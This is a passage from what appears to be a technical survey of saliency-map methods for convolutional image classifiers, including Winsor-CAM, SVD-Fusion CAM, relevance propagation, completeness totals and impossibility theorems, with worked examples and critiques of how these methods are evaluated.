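Wall and colleagues object that FullGrad adds all layers uniformly, so deep layers with large activations can dominate. Their own method, Winsor-CAM, computes a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer and weights the layers as follows:

1. Average the weights α_k of all feature maps in a layer, or take the largest, and set a negative result to zero. This is the layer's importance.
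2. Choose a percentile p and reduce every importance above it to that value.
3. Rescale the positive importances to lie between 0.1 and 1.
4. Enlarge the layers' maps to a common size and add them with these weights.

If four layers have importances of 1, 2, 3 and 10, clipping at 3 gives 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the last layer no longer outweighs the third. A low p brings out edges and textures, while a high p brings out broader shapes from deep layers. Wall and colleagues suggest that a doctor could move a slider and watch the map change.

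In Winsor-CAM, a layer's importance depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every class score of a ReLU network unchanged. The gradients at the first of these layers become ten times smaller, and so does its importance, but its Grad-CAM map stays the same because its activations are ten times larger. Winsor-CAM can therefore give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

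The evaluation also favours the method. On 928 photographs from PASCAL VOC, Wall and colleagues tried 11 values of p for each image and reported the best result, separately for each measure. With a DenseNet-121, the overlap between the thresholded map and the annotated object was 46.8%, compared with 39.0% for Grad-CAM, which produced only one map per image. They describe this as simulating a user who tunes p, but a user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which setting is best. Picking the best of 11 independent tries would raise a random score by about 1.6 standard deviations, though the advantage here must be smaller because neighbouring values of p give similar maps. In a fairer comparison, with p fixed across images, even the worst value beat FullGrad on every measure.

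### Keeping the main patterns of the gradient

Grad-CAM removes all spatial detail from the gradient and HiResCAM keeps all of it. SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, keeps an adjustable part. It starts from their table of gradients, G (cells by feature maps). A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this table as a sum of simple ones:

G = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each u_i is a pattern over the cells, v_i is a mixture of feature maps, and σ_i is the strength of the term. The method keeps the first r terms, which give the best possible approximation of G with that many terms. The result M supplies the weights:

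L(p) = ReLU( Σ_k M_k(p) A_k(p) )

With r = 1 this becomes

L(p) = ReLU( σ₁ u₁(p) Σ_k v₁(k) A_k(p) )

which is an ordinary CAM sum multiplied by one spatial pattern. If r includes every term, M equals G and the method is HiResCAM. Grad-CAM is the opposite limit: it replaces the pattern over the cells with a flat one before looking at the gradients.

Here is an example with four cells and two feature maps:

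| Cell | Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM | SVD, r = 1 | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 3.98 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.93 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 0.1, −0.2 | 4.55 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.95 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM is brightest at the third cell, where the gradients are close to zero. HiResCAM has a small value there, which comes from the second term of the decomposition and disappears when r = 1.

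On real images, the weak terms make up most of the gradient, so dropping them may discard more than noise. The method keeps one to three terms, and even the first five account for only 63 to 69% of the sum of squares. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that the method represents the gradient less accurately to make the map more concentrated. Locating objects better than HiResCAM's map is not evidence that such a map describes the network better.

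M keeps u₁ and v₁ together, which matters because the decomposition does not fix their signs. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged but negates a map made from v₁ alone. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tried v₁ alone on the 859 brain scans from their tumour test. Its sign was opposite to the mean gradient's on every scan, and the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour on only 0.9% of them. Correcting the sign raised this to 22.2%.

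### What fusing two layers gains

SVD-Fusion CAM combines the deepest layer at each chosen resolution, since neighbouring layers often share the same grid. It rescales and enlarges the layers' maps, then takes a weighted average. Using a separate set of images, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose grids of 30 by 30 and 8 by 8 cells with equal weights for the brain scans. For PASCAL VOC photographs, they chose 28 by 28 and 7 by 7, with two thirds of the weight on the coarser grid.

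They then tested whether fusion helps by itself or only with spatial weights. For comparison, they used SVD-Grad-CAM, which also decomposes the gradients but reduces them to one weight per feature map. Both methods used the same networks, layers and fusion rule. The table gives the lift, which is 1 for a uniform map, and the accuracy in the pointing game:

| Weights | Layers | Brain scans: lift | Brain scans: pointing game | VOC: lift | VOC: pointing game |
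|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per feature map | Deepest | 1.63 | 20.5% | 1.54 | 90.0% |
| One per feature map | Two fused | 1.47 | 18.7% | 1.46 | 90.5% |
| Spatial | Deepest | 2.19 | 25.8% | 1.72 | 91.2% |
| Spatial | Two fused | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

On the brain scans, fusion with one weight per feature map lowered pointing-game accuracy by 1.8 points, while fusion with spatial weights raised it by 17.5 points. The example of the gazelle and the fence suggests why. A feature map for edges is active along the skull as well as the tumour, so a single weight brings both into the final map. SVD-Grad-CAM did tend to highlight the outer contour of the head. The result also casts doubt on Winsor-CAM, which uses one weight per feature map in every layer. Wall and colleagues found that including earlier layers improved localisation, but they used photographs and weighted the layers differently.

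Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose the layers and their weights to suit the spatial method and did not tune them for SVD-Grad-CAM. Tuning them might remove the 1.8-point loss, but it seems unlikely to produce a gain near 17.5 points.

Fusion helps small targets most, as the rule about the number of cells predicts. On VOC, it raised pointing-game accuracy by 21.4 points for objects that covered less than 5% of the image, but only by 1.0 point for those that covered more than 35%. The trend is weak for individual images, with a rank correlation of −0.16 between object size and gain. Among the tumours, the pattern is less clear:

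| Tumour | Cells on the 8 × 8 grid | Deepest layer | Two fused | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | 0.90 | 7.3% | 27.7% | 20.4 points |
| Glioma | 2.47 | 14.6% | 23.6% | 9.0 points |
| Meningioma | 2.98 | 53.4% | 75.1% | 21.7 points |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues say that the gain was smaller for the two larger tumour types. This is true of the relative gain, as accuracy rose 3.8-fold for pituitary tumours and by a smaller factor for the other two. But meningiomas gained slightly more in percentage points than pituitary tumours did.

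SVD-Fusion CAM also beat eight other methods on the brain scans. Its lift was 2.31, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM, the next best. In the pointing game it scored 43.3%, compared with 30.7% for LayerCAM and 25.4% for HiResCAM. But the other eight methods used only the deepest layer, even LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues designed to use several layers. When SVD-Fusion CAM also used one layer, it led HiResCAM by only 0.5 points in the pointing game, so nearly all of its 17.9-point lead came with the second layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not report results for HiResCAM with layers fused in the same way, which would show whether the decomposition adds anything. LayerCAM's second place in the pointing game is also weak evidence about the classifier, because randomising the classifier's last layer hardly changes LayerCAM's map.

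The more concentrated maps did worse on some other measures. On VOC, the overlap between the thresholded map and the annotated box was 26.1% for SVD-Fusion CAM with two layers and 37.8% for Grad-CAM, whose broad maps fill large boxes better. On 180 brain scans, fusion worsened the deletion score from 0.45 to 0.51, where lower is better, and hardly changed the insertion score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the deletion score worsened because deleting scattered pixels damages the picture less coherently than deleting one blob. They recommend fusion when the target covers fewer than about four cells, and the deepest layer alone otherwise. Fusion takes 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

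Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM differently, on 1,000 ImageNet images without annotated positions. They measured its effect with ARCC, a composite score that is higher when a map ranks pixels well in a removal test, is compact and stays stable. The table shows each method's score at a shallow layer, before and after refinement. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer convolutional network and Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer.

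| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

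On the three convolutional networks, refinement helped every method except Guided Grad-CAM, which already combines a coarse map with pixel-level detail. On the transformer, it helped only Score-CAM. On VGG-11, DeepLift, which does not require choosing a layer, scored 0.54 and beat all the refined maps. These results show that deep layers can clean up a shallow map. The comparison did not include the ordinary map from the last layer, so whether the refined map is better than that one remains untested here.

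The size of the gains also depends partly on how ARCC rewards compactness. Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product of the maps with their geometric mean, which is a root of the same product. For Grad-CAM++, the product scored 0.63 and the geometric mean 0.57. The researchers suggest that multiplication filters noise more effectively. But taking a root never changes the order of the pixels, so both maps must do equally well in the removal test, and the difference comes entirely from the other two parts of the score.

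In both studies, a shallow layer is useful once something restricts it to the right places. The gradient in each cell does this in SVD-Fusion CAM, and the deeper maps do it in RefineCAM. This would explain why RefineCAM improves Grad-CAM++, which has only one weight per feature map, while averaging two layers did not help SVD-Grad-CAM. But the evidence is indirect, because the studies used different networks and measures.

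### Changing the backward pass

Other methods go all the way back to the pixels but change the rules of backpropagation to get a cleaner picture. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, compare the ordinary gradient with DeconvNet, an early method that projects a layer's activity back to the image. Both reverse pooling and convolution in the same way and differ only at the ReLU. The gradient passes a signal back where the ReLU's input was positive during the forward pass. DeconvNet passes it back where the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

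| Input of the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation leaves the network's forward pass unchanged but removes negative signals at each ReLU on the backward pass. This gives cleaner outlines, but the result is no longer the gradient of the class score. Suppose the score is y = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x), with separate ReLUs. For positive x, the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so the score falls as x rises. Guided backpropagation discards the −3 and returns 2, which wrongly indicates that the score rises with x.

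Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the pixel map from guided backpropagation by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes it as a hybrid that combines the strengths of CAM and pixel-level methods. The coarse Grad-CAM map makes the result more specific to the class, but the fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation's altered rule. Localisation tests may not detect this reliance on the altered rule. When the *Grad-CAM* paper used the guided rule to compute Grad-CAM's weights, the localisation error fell only from 59.65% to 59.14%. With DeconvNet's rule, it rose to 83.95%.

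Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score itself. It starts with the whole score at the output and moves it back layer by layer, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_m a_m w_mj ) · R_j

Here a_i is the activation of input i, w_ij is the weight from input i to unit j of the next layer, and R is the relevance. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with relevance 8, they get relevances of 6 and 2.

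In a ReLU network without constants, this basic rule gives exactly gradient times activation. Suppose R_j = a_j g_j holds in one layer. For an active unit, a_j equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel and leave R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j = a_i g_i for the layer below. At the output, the relevance is the score and the gradient is 1, so the equation holds there and therefore in every layer. The basic rule thus describes the deployed network and has the same noise as its gradient.

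Variants that suppress the noise can lose this link. One common variant counts only positive contributions. If two inputs contribute 6 and −4 to a score of 2, it gives the first input 2 and the second 0, so the map omits the evidence against the class. Anyone presenting such a map therefore has to state which rule they used.

*Relevance-CAM* (2021) weights the feature maps of intermediate layers by relevance instead of gradients. It reports class-specific maps even from shallow layers, where gradients are noisy. This suggests that shallow layers hold some class-specific information, contrary to the usual view, and that part of the difficulty is finding the right weights.

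### Changing the network

Removing the last reduction in size also makes the last grid finer. If the final stage of a ResNet uses a stride of 1 instead of 2, its grid has 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The later filters were trained on inputs at the old spacing, so their weights have to be spread apart to match (dilation). Away from the borders, a quarter of the new cells have exactly the old values. The others have the values the original network would compute if the image were shifted by 16 pixels horizontally, vertically or both. This gives the half-cell shifts of the previous section in a single pass, with about four times the computation in the final stage.

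With global average pooling, however, this change makes the class score the mean over 196 cells instead of 49, so the score can differ from the deployed network's and even change the predicted class. Three quarters of the cells are not used to compute the original score. The map fully explains the prediction only if the modified network is the one deployed. The change does not work directly for VGG, whose first fully connected layer accepts only a 7 by 7 grid.

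*F-CAM* trains its added layers, called a decoder, on pixels sampled at random from the foreground and background of the coarse CAM map. If the coarse map highlights the snow behind a husky, the decoder may draw a sharp outline around the snow. The class evidence still comes from the original classifier, provided that training leaves it unchanged, but the outline comes from the decoder, which plays no part in classifying the image.

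Englebert and colleagues point out that an earlier "expansion network" must be trained separately for every classifier, and that at the time it existed only for DenseNet and some of ImageNet's animal classes. LayerCAM, Zoom-CAM and SVD-Fusion CAM need no such training. They use the deployed network's own activations and gradients, though they also discard or rescale some of them.

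## Checking what the total mass of a map means

Papers on saliency maps often support a method by proving what its map's values add up to. Each proof has its own conditions, and a correct total doesn't show that the mass is in the right place. For example, if the class score is 6, a map whose values add up to 6 seems to account for the whole score, even if some of that total is assigned to the wrong part of the image.

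### The totals of CAM methods

For CAM, the total follows from the way a network with global average pooling computes the class score, as a constant b plus the weighted means of the feature maps. Before the ReLU, the CAM map contains the same products without the division by the number of cells N, so its values add up to

Σ_p Σ_k w_k A_k(p) = N · (y − b)

On a 7 by 7 grid, the values of the CAM map add up to 49(y − b), where y is the score and b is its constant. In such a network, HiResCAM's map is the CAM map divided by N, the number of grid positions, so its values add up to y − b.

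HiResCAM has the same total without a pooling layer, provided that a single linear layer follows the feature maps. The score is then b + Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) A_k(p), with a separate weight for every cell of every map, and the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. Gradient times activation therefore gives the products that the network adds up, which is the core of the proof by Draelos and Carin. The constant b is the score the layer would return if all feature maps were zero. It does not belong to any cell, so HiResCAM divides up the difference between the actual score and b.

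If several layers follow, as in VGG, the total can be wrong. Suppose there is one cell with A = 4 and the score is y = ReLU(2A − 3) = 5. The gradient is 2, so the map's only value is 8, which is neither the score nor its difference from the score at A = 0. Cai proves that HiResCAM's values add up to the score minus the score without any cells, but only when the network is replaced with its linear approximation around the actual feature maps. Where the score has levelled off, this approximation can miss the whole difference. With y = 1 − max(1 − A, 0) and A = 2, HiResCAM's total is 0 instead of 1.

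XGrad-CAM's map has the same total as HiResCAM's, whatever layers follow, provided no feature map sums to zero. XGrad-CAM weights feature map k by Σ_p A_k(p) g_k(p) divided by Σ_p A_k(p). Multiplying the feature map by this weight and adding up the cells cancels the denominator and leaves Σ_p A_k(p) g_k(p), which is what feature map k adds to HiResCAM's total.

Grad-CAM multiplies the mean gradient by the sum of the feature map, so feature map k adds N times the product of the two means. This differs from HiResCAM's amount by

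Σ_p g_k(p) A_k(p) − N · mean(g_k) · mean(A_k) = N · cov(g_k, A_k)

where cov is the covariance of gradient and activation over the cells. If the network gives more weight to the cells where a feature map is active, Grad-CAM's total is too low. The two totals agree if the gradient is the same in every cell, as it is just before global average pooling. Otherwise they agree only if the covariances of the feature maps happen to cancel.

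### A correct total in the wrong place

In the four-cell example, the score is 6 and there is no constant. The HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM maps each add up to 6, while the Grad-CAM map adds up to 5. The covariance is 0.25, and four times this is the 1 missing from Grad-CAM's total. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM both put 40% of their mass on the bottom row, even though the weights there are zero. XGrad-CAM corrects the total from 5 to 6 by making every cell 20% brighter, which leaves each cell's share of the mass unchanged.

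Many other maps would also have the correct total, such as one with 1.5 in each cell or one with all 6 in a single cell of the bottom row. Completeness is only one equation, while the map has four values here, 49 on a 7 by 7 grid and 50,176 at the resolution of the image. A method needs some further property to place its mass correctly.

### Totals that start from the pixels

Integrated Gradients has an exact total even when the network is not linear, because it follows the score along the whole path from the reference image x′ to the image x. By the chain rule, the score changes along this path at the rate

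dy/dt = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · g_i(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives y(x) − y(x′) on the left and the sum of the map's values on the right. The argument requires a continuous score with a gradient at almost every point of the path, and enough steps to approximate the integral well.

The total of a saliency map has to be interpreted relative to a reference score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a constant function. If a network returns 5 for every image, no pixel affects the score, so every pixel should get zero. The values then add up to 0, not 5. This total matches the difference between the score and the reference score, since both are 5.

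The path can run through feature maps instead of images. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies Integrated Gradients to a deep layer, usually with zero feature maps as the reference. With that reference, the values add up to the score minus the score at zero feature maps, however many layers follow. For the levelled-off score above, this total is 1, compared with 0 for HiResCAM.

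In layer-wise relevance propagation, each unit passes on its relevance in fractions that add up to 1, so every layer has the same total, from the score to the pixels. If a unit also adds a constant, the total may not be preserved. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a unit, a constant contributes −4, and the unit has a relevance of 4. If the denominator of the fractions counts only the inputs, they get 3 and 1, which preserves the total but attributes the constant's effect to them. If the denominator includes the constant, they get 6 and 2, and the total over the inputs rises to 8. Software often also adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, which makes some relevance disappear.

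The equation behind FullGrad includes the constants explicitly. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so a ReLU network without constants satisfies y(t·x) = t·y(x) for any positive t. Differentiating both sides at t = 1 gives y = Σ_i x_i · ∂y/∂x_i. Treating each constant b_j as the weight of an extra input that is always 1 adds the terms b_j · ∂y/∂b_j. The equation holds only if every constant is included. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out that normalization layers contain hidden constants, such as running averages, which are often much larger than the explicit ones. Nonlinearities other than ReLU need a further correction term.

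The table lists the totals before any ReLU or rescaling of the finished map:

| Method | Sum of the values | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | N · (y − b) | Global average pooling and one linear layer follow |
| HiResCAM | y − b | One linear layer follows, with or without pooling |
| XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM's total | No feature map sums to zero |
| Grad-CAM | HiResCAM's total minus N times the covariances | None |
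| Integrated Gradients | y(x) − y(x′) | Enough steps along the path |
| Relevance propagation | y | Denominators contain only the inputs' contributions |
| Full gradients | y | ReLU network, with every constant included |

For the CAM methods, y must be the raw class score. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0 and no constants, the probability of the first class is 0.88. But by Cai's formula for probability maps, a HiResCAM map of that probability adds up to only 0.88 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.21.

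Two complete methods can also assign the same score to entirely different places. For y = 1 − max(1 − x, 0) at x = 2, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero assigns the whole score of 1 to x, while the full-gradient equation assigns it all to the constant at the front of the formula. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable here, because Integrated Gradients describes the rise from the reference and the full-gradient equation describes the formula that applies near x = 2. It is not a good defence of XGrad-CAM in the four-cell example, where the bottom row plays no part in the score.

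### How the finished picture loses its total

The ReLU is usually the first step to change the total. In the version of the four-cell example with weights of −1 in the bottom row, HiResCAM's values are 4, 2, −3 and −1, which add up to the score of 2. After the ReLU they add up to 6. Setting the negative values to zero raises the total by their combined size, so the finished map overstates the score most when there is a lot of evidence against the class.

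Upsampling a map from 7 by 7 cells to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the total by 1,024, because each cell becomes 32 by 32 pixels. Dividing by 1,024 would undo this, but some software also changes the cells' shares of the total. It places the centres of the outermost cells on the image's edge pixels instead of in the middle of their blocks, so a value in a corner cell adds only about a quarter as much to the total as the same value in the interior.

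Rescaling a map to between 0 and 1 removes any remaining information about its total. HiResCAM's values of 4, 2, 0 and 0 become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and so do 40, 20, 0 and 0. Heatmaps for a score of 6 and a score of 60 can therefore look identical. Dividing by the maximum preserves each value's share of the total, but many programs subtract the minimum first. This turns Grad-CAM's values of 2, 1, 1.5 and 0.5 into 1, 0.33, 0.67 and 0, and the bottom row's share falls from 40% to 33%. Anyone who reports a share of the mass should state how they rescaled the map.

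The total of FullGrad's heatmap loses its meaning in a similar way. The method takes the absolute value of each grid, rescales it and enlarges it before adding the grids together. The map omits the constants of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret chose these steps because the resulting maps did well in tests that remove pixels and measure the effect on the network. In a different test, which turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, maps that kept their signs did much better. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the steps to suit the application.

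The total is most useful before any of this, as a check on the software. If one linear layer follows the feature maps, HiResCAM's unprocessed values must add up to y − b. If they don't, the program may have used the wrong layer, the wrong class, or a probability instead of the class score.

### A bound on how the mass follows the score

SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the strongest terms of the gradient, so it gives up the exact total. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, which they call Proposition 1: if the activations change slightly, the mass of the map should change by nearly as much as the score. Let G be the table of gradients, A the table of activations and W the weights that a method uses in place of G. Write ⟨W, A⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries, which is the map's mass before the ReLU. A small change ΔA in the activations, with the weights held fixed,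 changes the mass by ⟨W, ΔA⟩ and the score by about ⟨G, ΔA⟩. The proposition bounds the difference:

|⟨G, ΔA⟩ − ⟨W, ΔA⟩| ≤ ‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

The proof combines two standard results. The left-hand side equals |⟨G − W, ΔA⟩|, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the product of the two sizes. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem then establishes that, among all tables of rank at most r, the first r terms of the singular value decomposition come closest to G. With these terms as the weights, the bound becomes

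√(1 − η_r) · ‖G‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where η_r is the fraction of the gradient's sum of squares (its energy) that the first r terms hold. Grad-CAM's weights also have rank one, but their spatial pattern is flat, so its bound is never lower than the bound for r = 1. HiResCAM uses W = G, and its bound is zero.

For SVD-Fusion CAM the bound is very loose. The first term holds 30% of the energy on the brain scans and 35% on the PASCAL VOC photographs, so the bound is √0.70 = 0.84 or √0.65 = 0.81 times ‖G‖·‖ΔA‖. A blank map, with W = 0, has a bound of 1 on this scale. Keeping the first term therefore improves the guarantee by only 16 to 19% compared with an empty picture. These are the bounds for more terms and for the finer grids, calculated from the median energies:

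| Images and grid | 1 term | 3 terms | 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 8 × 8 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans, 30 × 30 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| VOC, 7 × 7 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| VOC, 28 × 28 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The same fractions apply to random changes, which matters because errors can be small in practice even when a worst-case bound is loose. If every entry of ΔA is independent noise of equal strength, the typical error is proportional to ‖G − W‖ and the typical change in the score to ‖G‖. With one term, the typical error is then more than 80% of the typical change. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that the proposition does not predict how well a map locates objects.

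### Completeness against weak dependence

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so in a region around almost any image it computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret call a saliency map weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout such a region, as the plain gradient does. They define completeness broadly, requiring only that some fixed formula recover the score, or its difference from a reference score, from the maps and the images. They prove that, in general, no saliency map can be both weakly dependent and complete.

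The proof is based on comparing the number of values in a linear function and in a saliency map. With D pixel values, each linear piece has D weights and one constant, but a saliency map has only D values, so different linear functions must share a map. For example, y = 2x + 1 and y = 2x + 5 both have gradient 2, but at x = 3 their scores are 7 and 11, and no formula can get both scores from the same gradient and input. The argument also requires the map to change continuously with the weights. Otherwise, a map could store two numbers in one value by alternating their digits, though no practical method does this.

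The constants cancel if the image and the reference image lie in the same linear region. The problem also doesn't arise if the network has no constants. Srinivas and Fleuret call these corner cases, which is accurate for trained image classifiers.

They illustrate the conflict with Integrated Gradients. A ReLU network can compute a version of their example:

y = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

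When both inputs are between 0 and 1, this is x₁ + 3x₂. When both are above 1, it is 3x₁ + x₂. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points the score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet the ranking of the inputs reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but the values correctly describe what each input contributes along the path: x₂ contributes most of the rise up to (1, 1), and x₁ most of the rise after that. The gradient is the better measure of the effect of a small change.

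Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the impossibility result by reporting more numbers than a map can hold. They give the pixel gradient together with one term for every constant, and this full set is complete and does not change within a linear region. They acknowledge that the impossibility applies again once these numbers are merged into one heatmap.

### A correct total and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a complete map can tell a user what would happen if part of the input changed. Its result covers complete methods that are also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the inputs, both have these two properties.

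Consider a score that depends on a single pixel value x, with a reference of 0 and an actual value of 2. A complete method must give the pixel y(2) − y(0), whatever happens in between. For positive x, compare three functions:

| Score | Value in the map | Effect of slightly raising x at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | Rises |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Falls |
| 3 − x | −2 | Falls |

The first two functions have the same value in the map, but their scores move in opposite directions. The last two are identical near x = 2 but have different values in the map.

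The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user decides from a pixel's value in the map whether raising the pixel would raise or lower the score. Take the user's lowest chance of being right over all possible networks where the score rises, and the lowest chance over all those where it falls. These two chances add up to at most 1, and a coin toss also reaches 1. The theorem requires that the reference lie outside the range of changes in question and that the possible networks include enough piecewise linear functions. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result from single inputs to groups, so it also applies to questions about a whole region of the image.

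The theorem does not apply to questions about cells when HiResCAM is used on a single linear layer, because every possible function from the cells to the score is linear. If a cell's activation is positive, the sign of its contribution shows whether increasing the activation would raise or lower the score. This does not hold for pixels, which affect the cells through many nonlinear layers.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested convolutional networks on three collections of small images, training ten networks for each. They took 20 test images and ten random pixels and changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the maps predicted the direction in which the output changed and which pixels had an unusually large effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, but the plain gradient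 and SmoothGrad, which are not complete, did no better. Completeness therefore cannot be the only cause of the failure on images. On tabular data with few inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing in some of the tests.

The theorem's counterexamples need only a few linear pieces, like the functions in the table. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore undersells the theorem when it calls it unsurprising on the grounds that a linear summary cannot capture a highly nonlinear function. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that attribution to single features fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attribution to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also traces the problem to correlation. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where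 "complete" describes a ranking and not a sum. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, but the proof requires several equally good models, whereas a saliency map explains one given network.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, identify conditions under which explanations are informative, meaning that they narrow down the predictions the model could make on other inputs. The gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the model's slope and curvature are limited tightly enough. For example, if the slope is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must stay between 1.9 and 2.1 within a distance of 0.1. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. A ReLU network has kinks where its slope jumps, so it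 does not satisfy a limit on curvature exactly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. Suppose that the output can change by at most as much as a pixel does, and that a user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. By their formula, n random changes detect it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 · 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

which is 92% for five runs, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together. For the ten pixels of a watermark, it is already about 20,000.

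## Checking whether mass can fall where the network cannot see

In the four-cell example, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM put 40% of their mass on cells that had no effect on the score. That network was invented. Such errors are hard to detect on a real network, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the image it used. One solution is to build a network in which part of the image cannot affect the class score. Any mass that a saliency map puts there is an error, whatever the network has learned.

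### A theorem about untrained networks

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) began with a network simple enough to analyse by hand. A convolutional layer with V filters produces V feature maps of h by w cells, and a ReLU sets their negative values to zero. Max-pooling shrinks each map to h′ by w′ cells, and a single linear layer computes the score. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of every pooled map. Its other weights and the filter weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

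The theorem states that, with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell is at least

(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here m is the patch of pixels that the filters cover at that cell, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The expectation is over the random weights. The same bound holds for cells in both halves, so it is positive in the unseen half wherever the patch is not completely black.

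The proof shows where each term comes from:

1. Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is the mean of its gradients. Max-pooling passes each window's gradient to one cell, so this mean equals the sum of the linear layer's weights for that map, divided by hw. Half of the h′w′ weights are zero, and the sum of the others is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ·√(h′w′/2). This step supplies the terms √(h′w′) and 1/(hw), and one factor of τ.
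2. Before the ReLU, each filter's response to the patch is Gaussian with standard deviation τ‖m‖. This supplies ‖m‖ and the other factor of τ.
3. For any given filters, the weighted sum of the feature maps at the cell is Gaussian with mean 0, so it is negative as often as it is positive. Grad-CAM's final ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, which makes the average positive.
4. The size of this average depends on Y, the sum of the squared filter responses at the cell. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, gives a probability of at least 1 − 20/V that Y is at least half its mean. Since Y grows in proportion to V, this step supplies √V · (1 − 20/V), which is the first term of the bound.

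The number 20 therefore comes from the method of proof. The exact expectation is positive even with a single filter, but with 20 or fewer filters the bound is zero or negative, and so uninformative.

For example, filters 5 pixels wide on a 28 by 28 picture of a handwritten digit give feature maps of 24 by 24 cells, which pooling can reduce to 12 by 12. With V = 64 and τ = 1, the bound is

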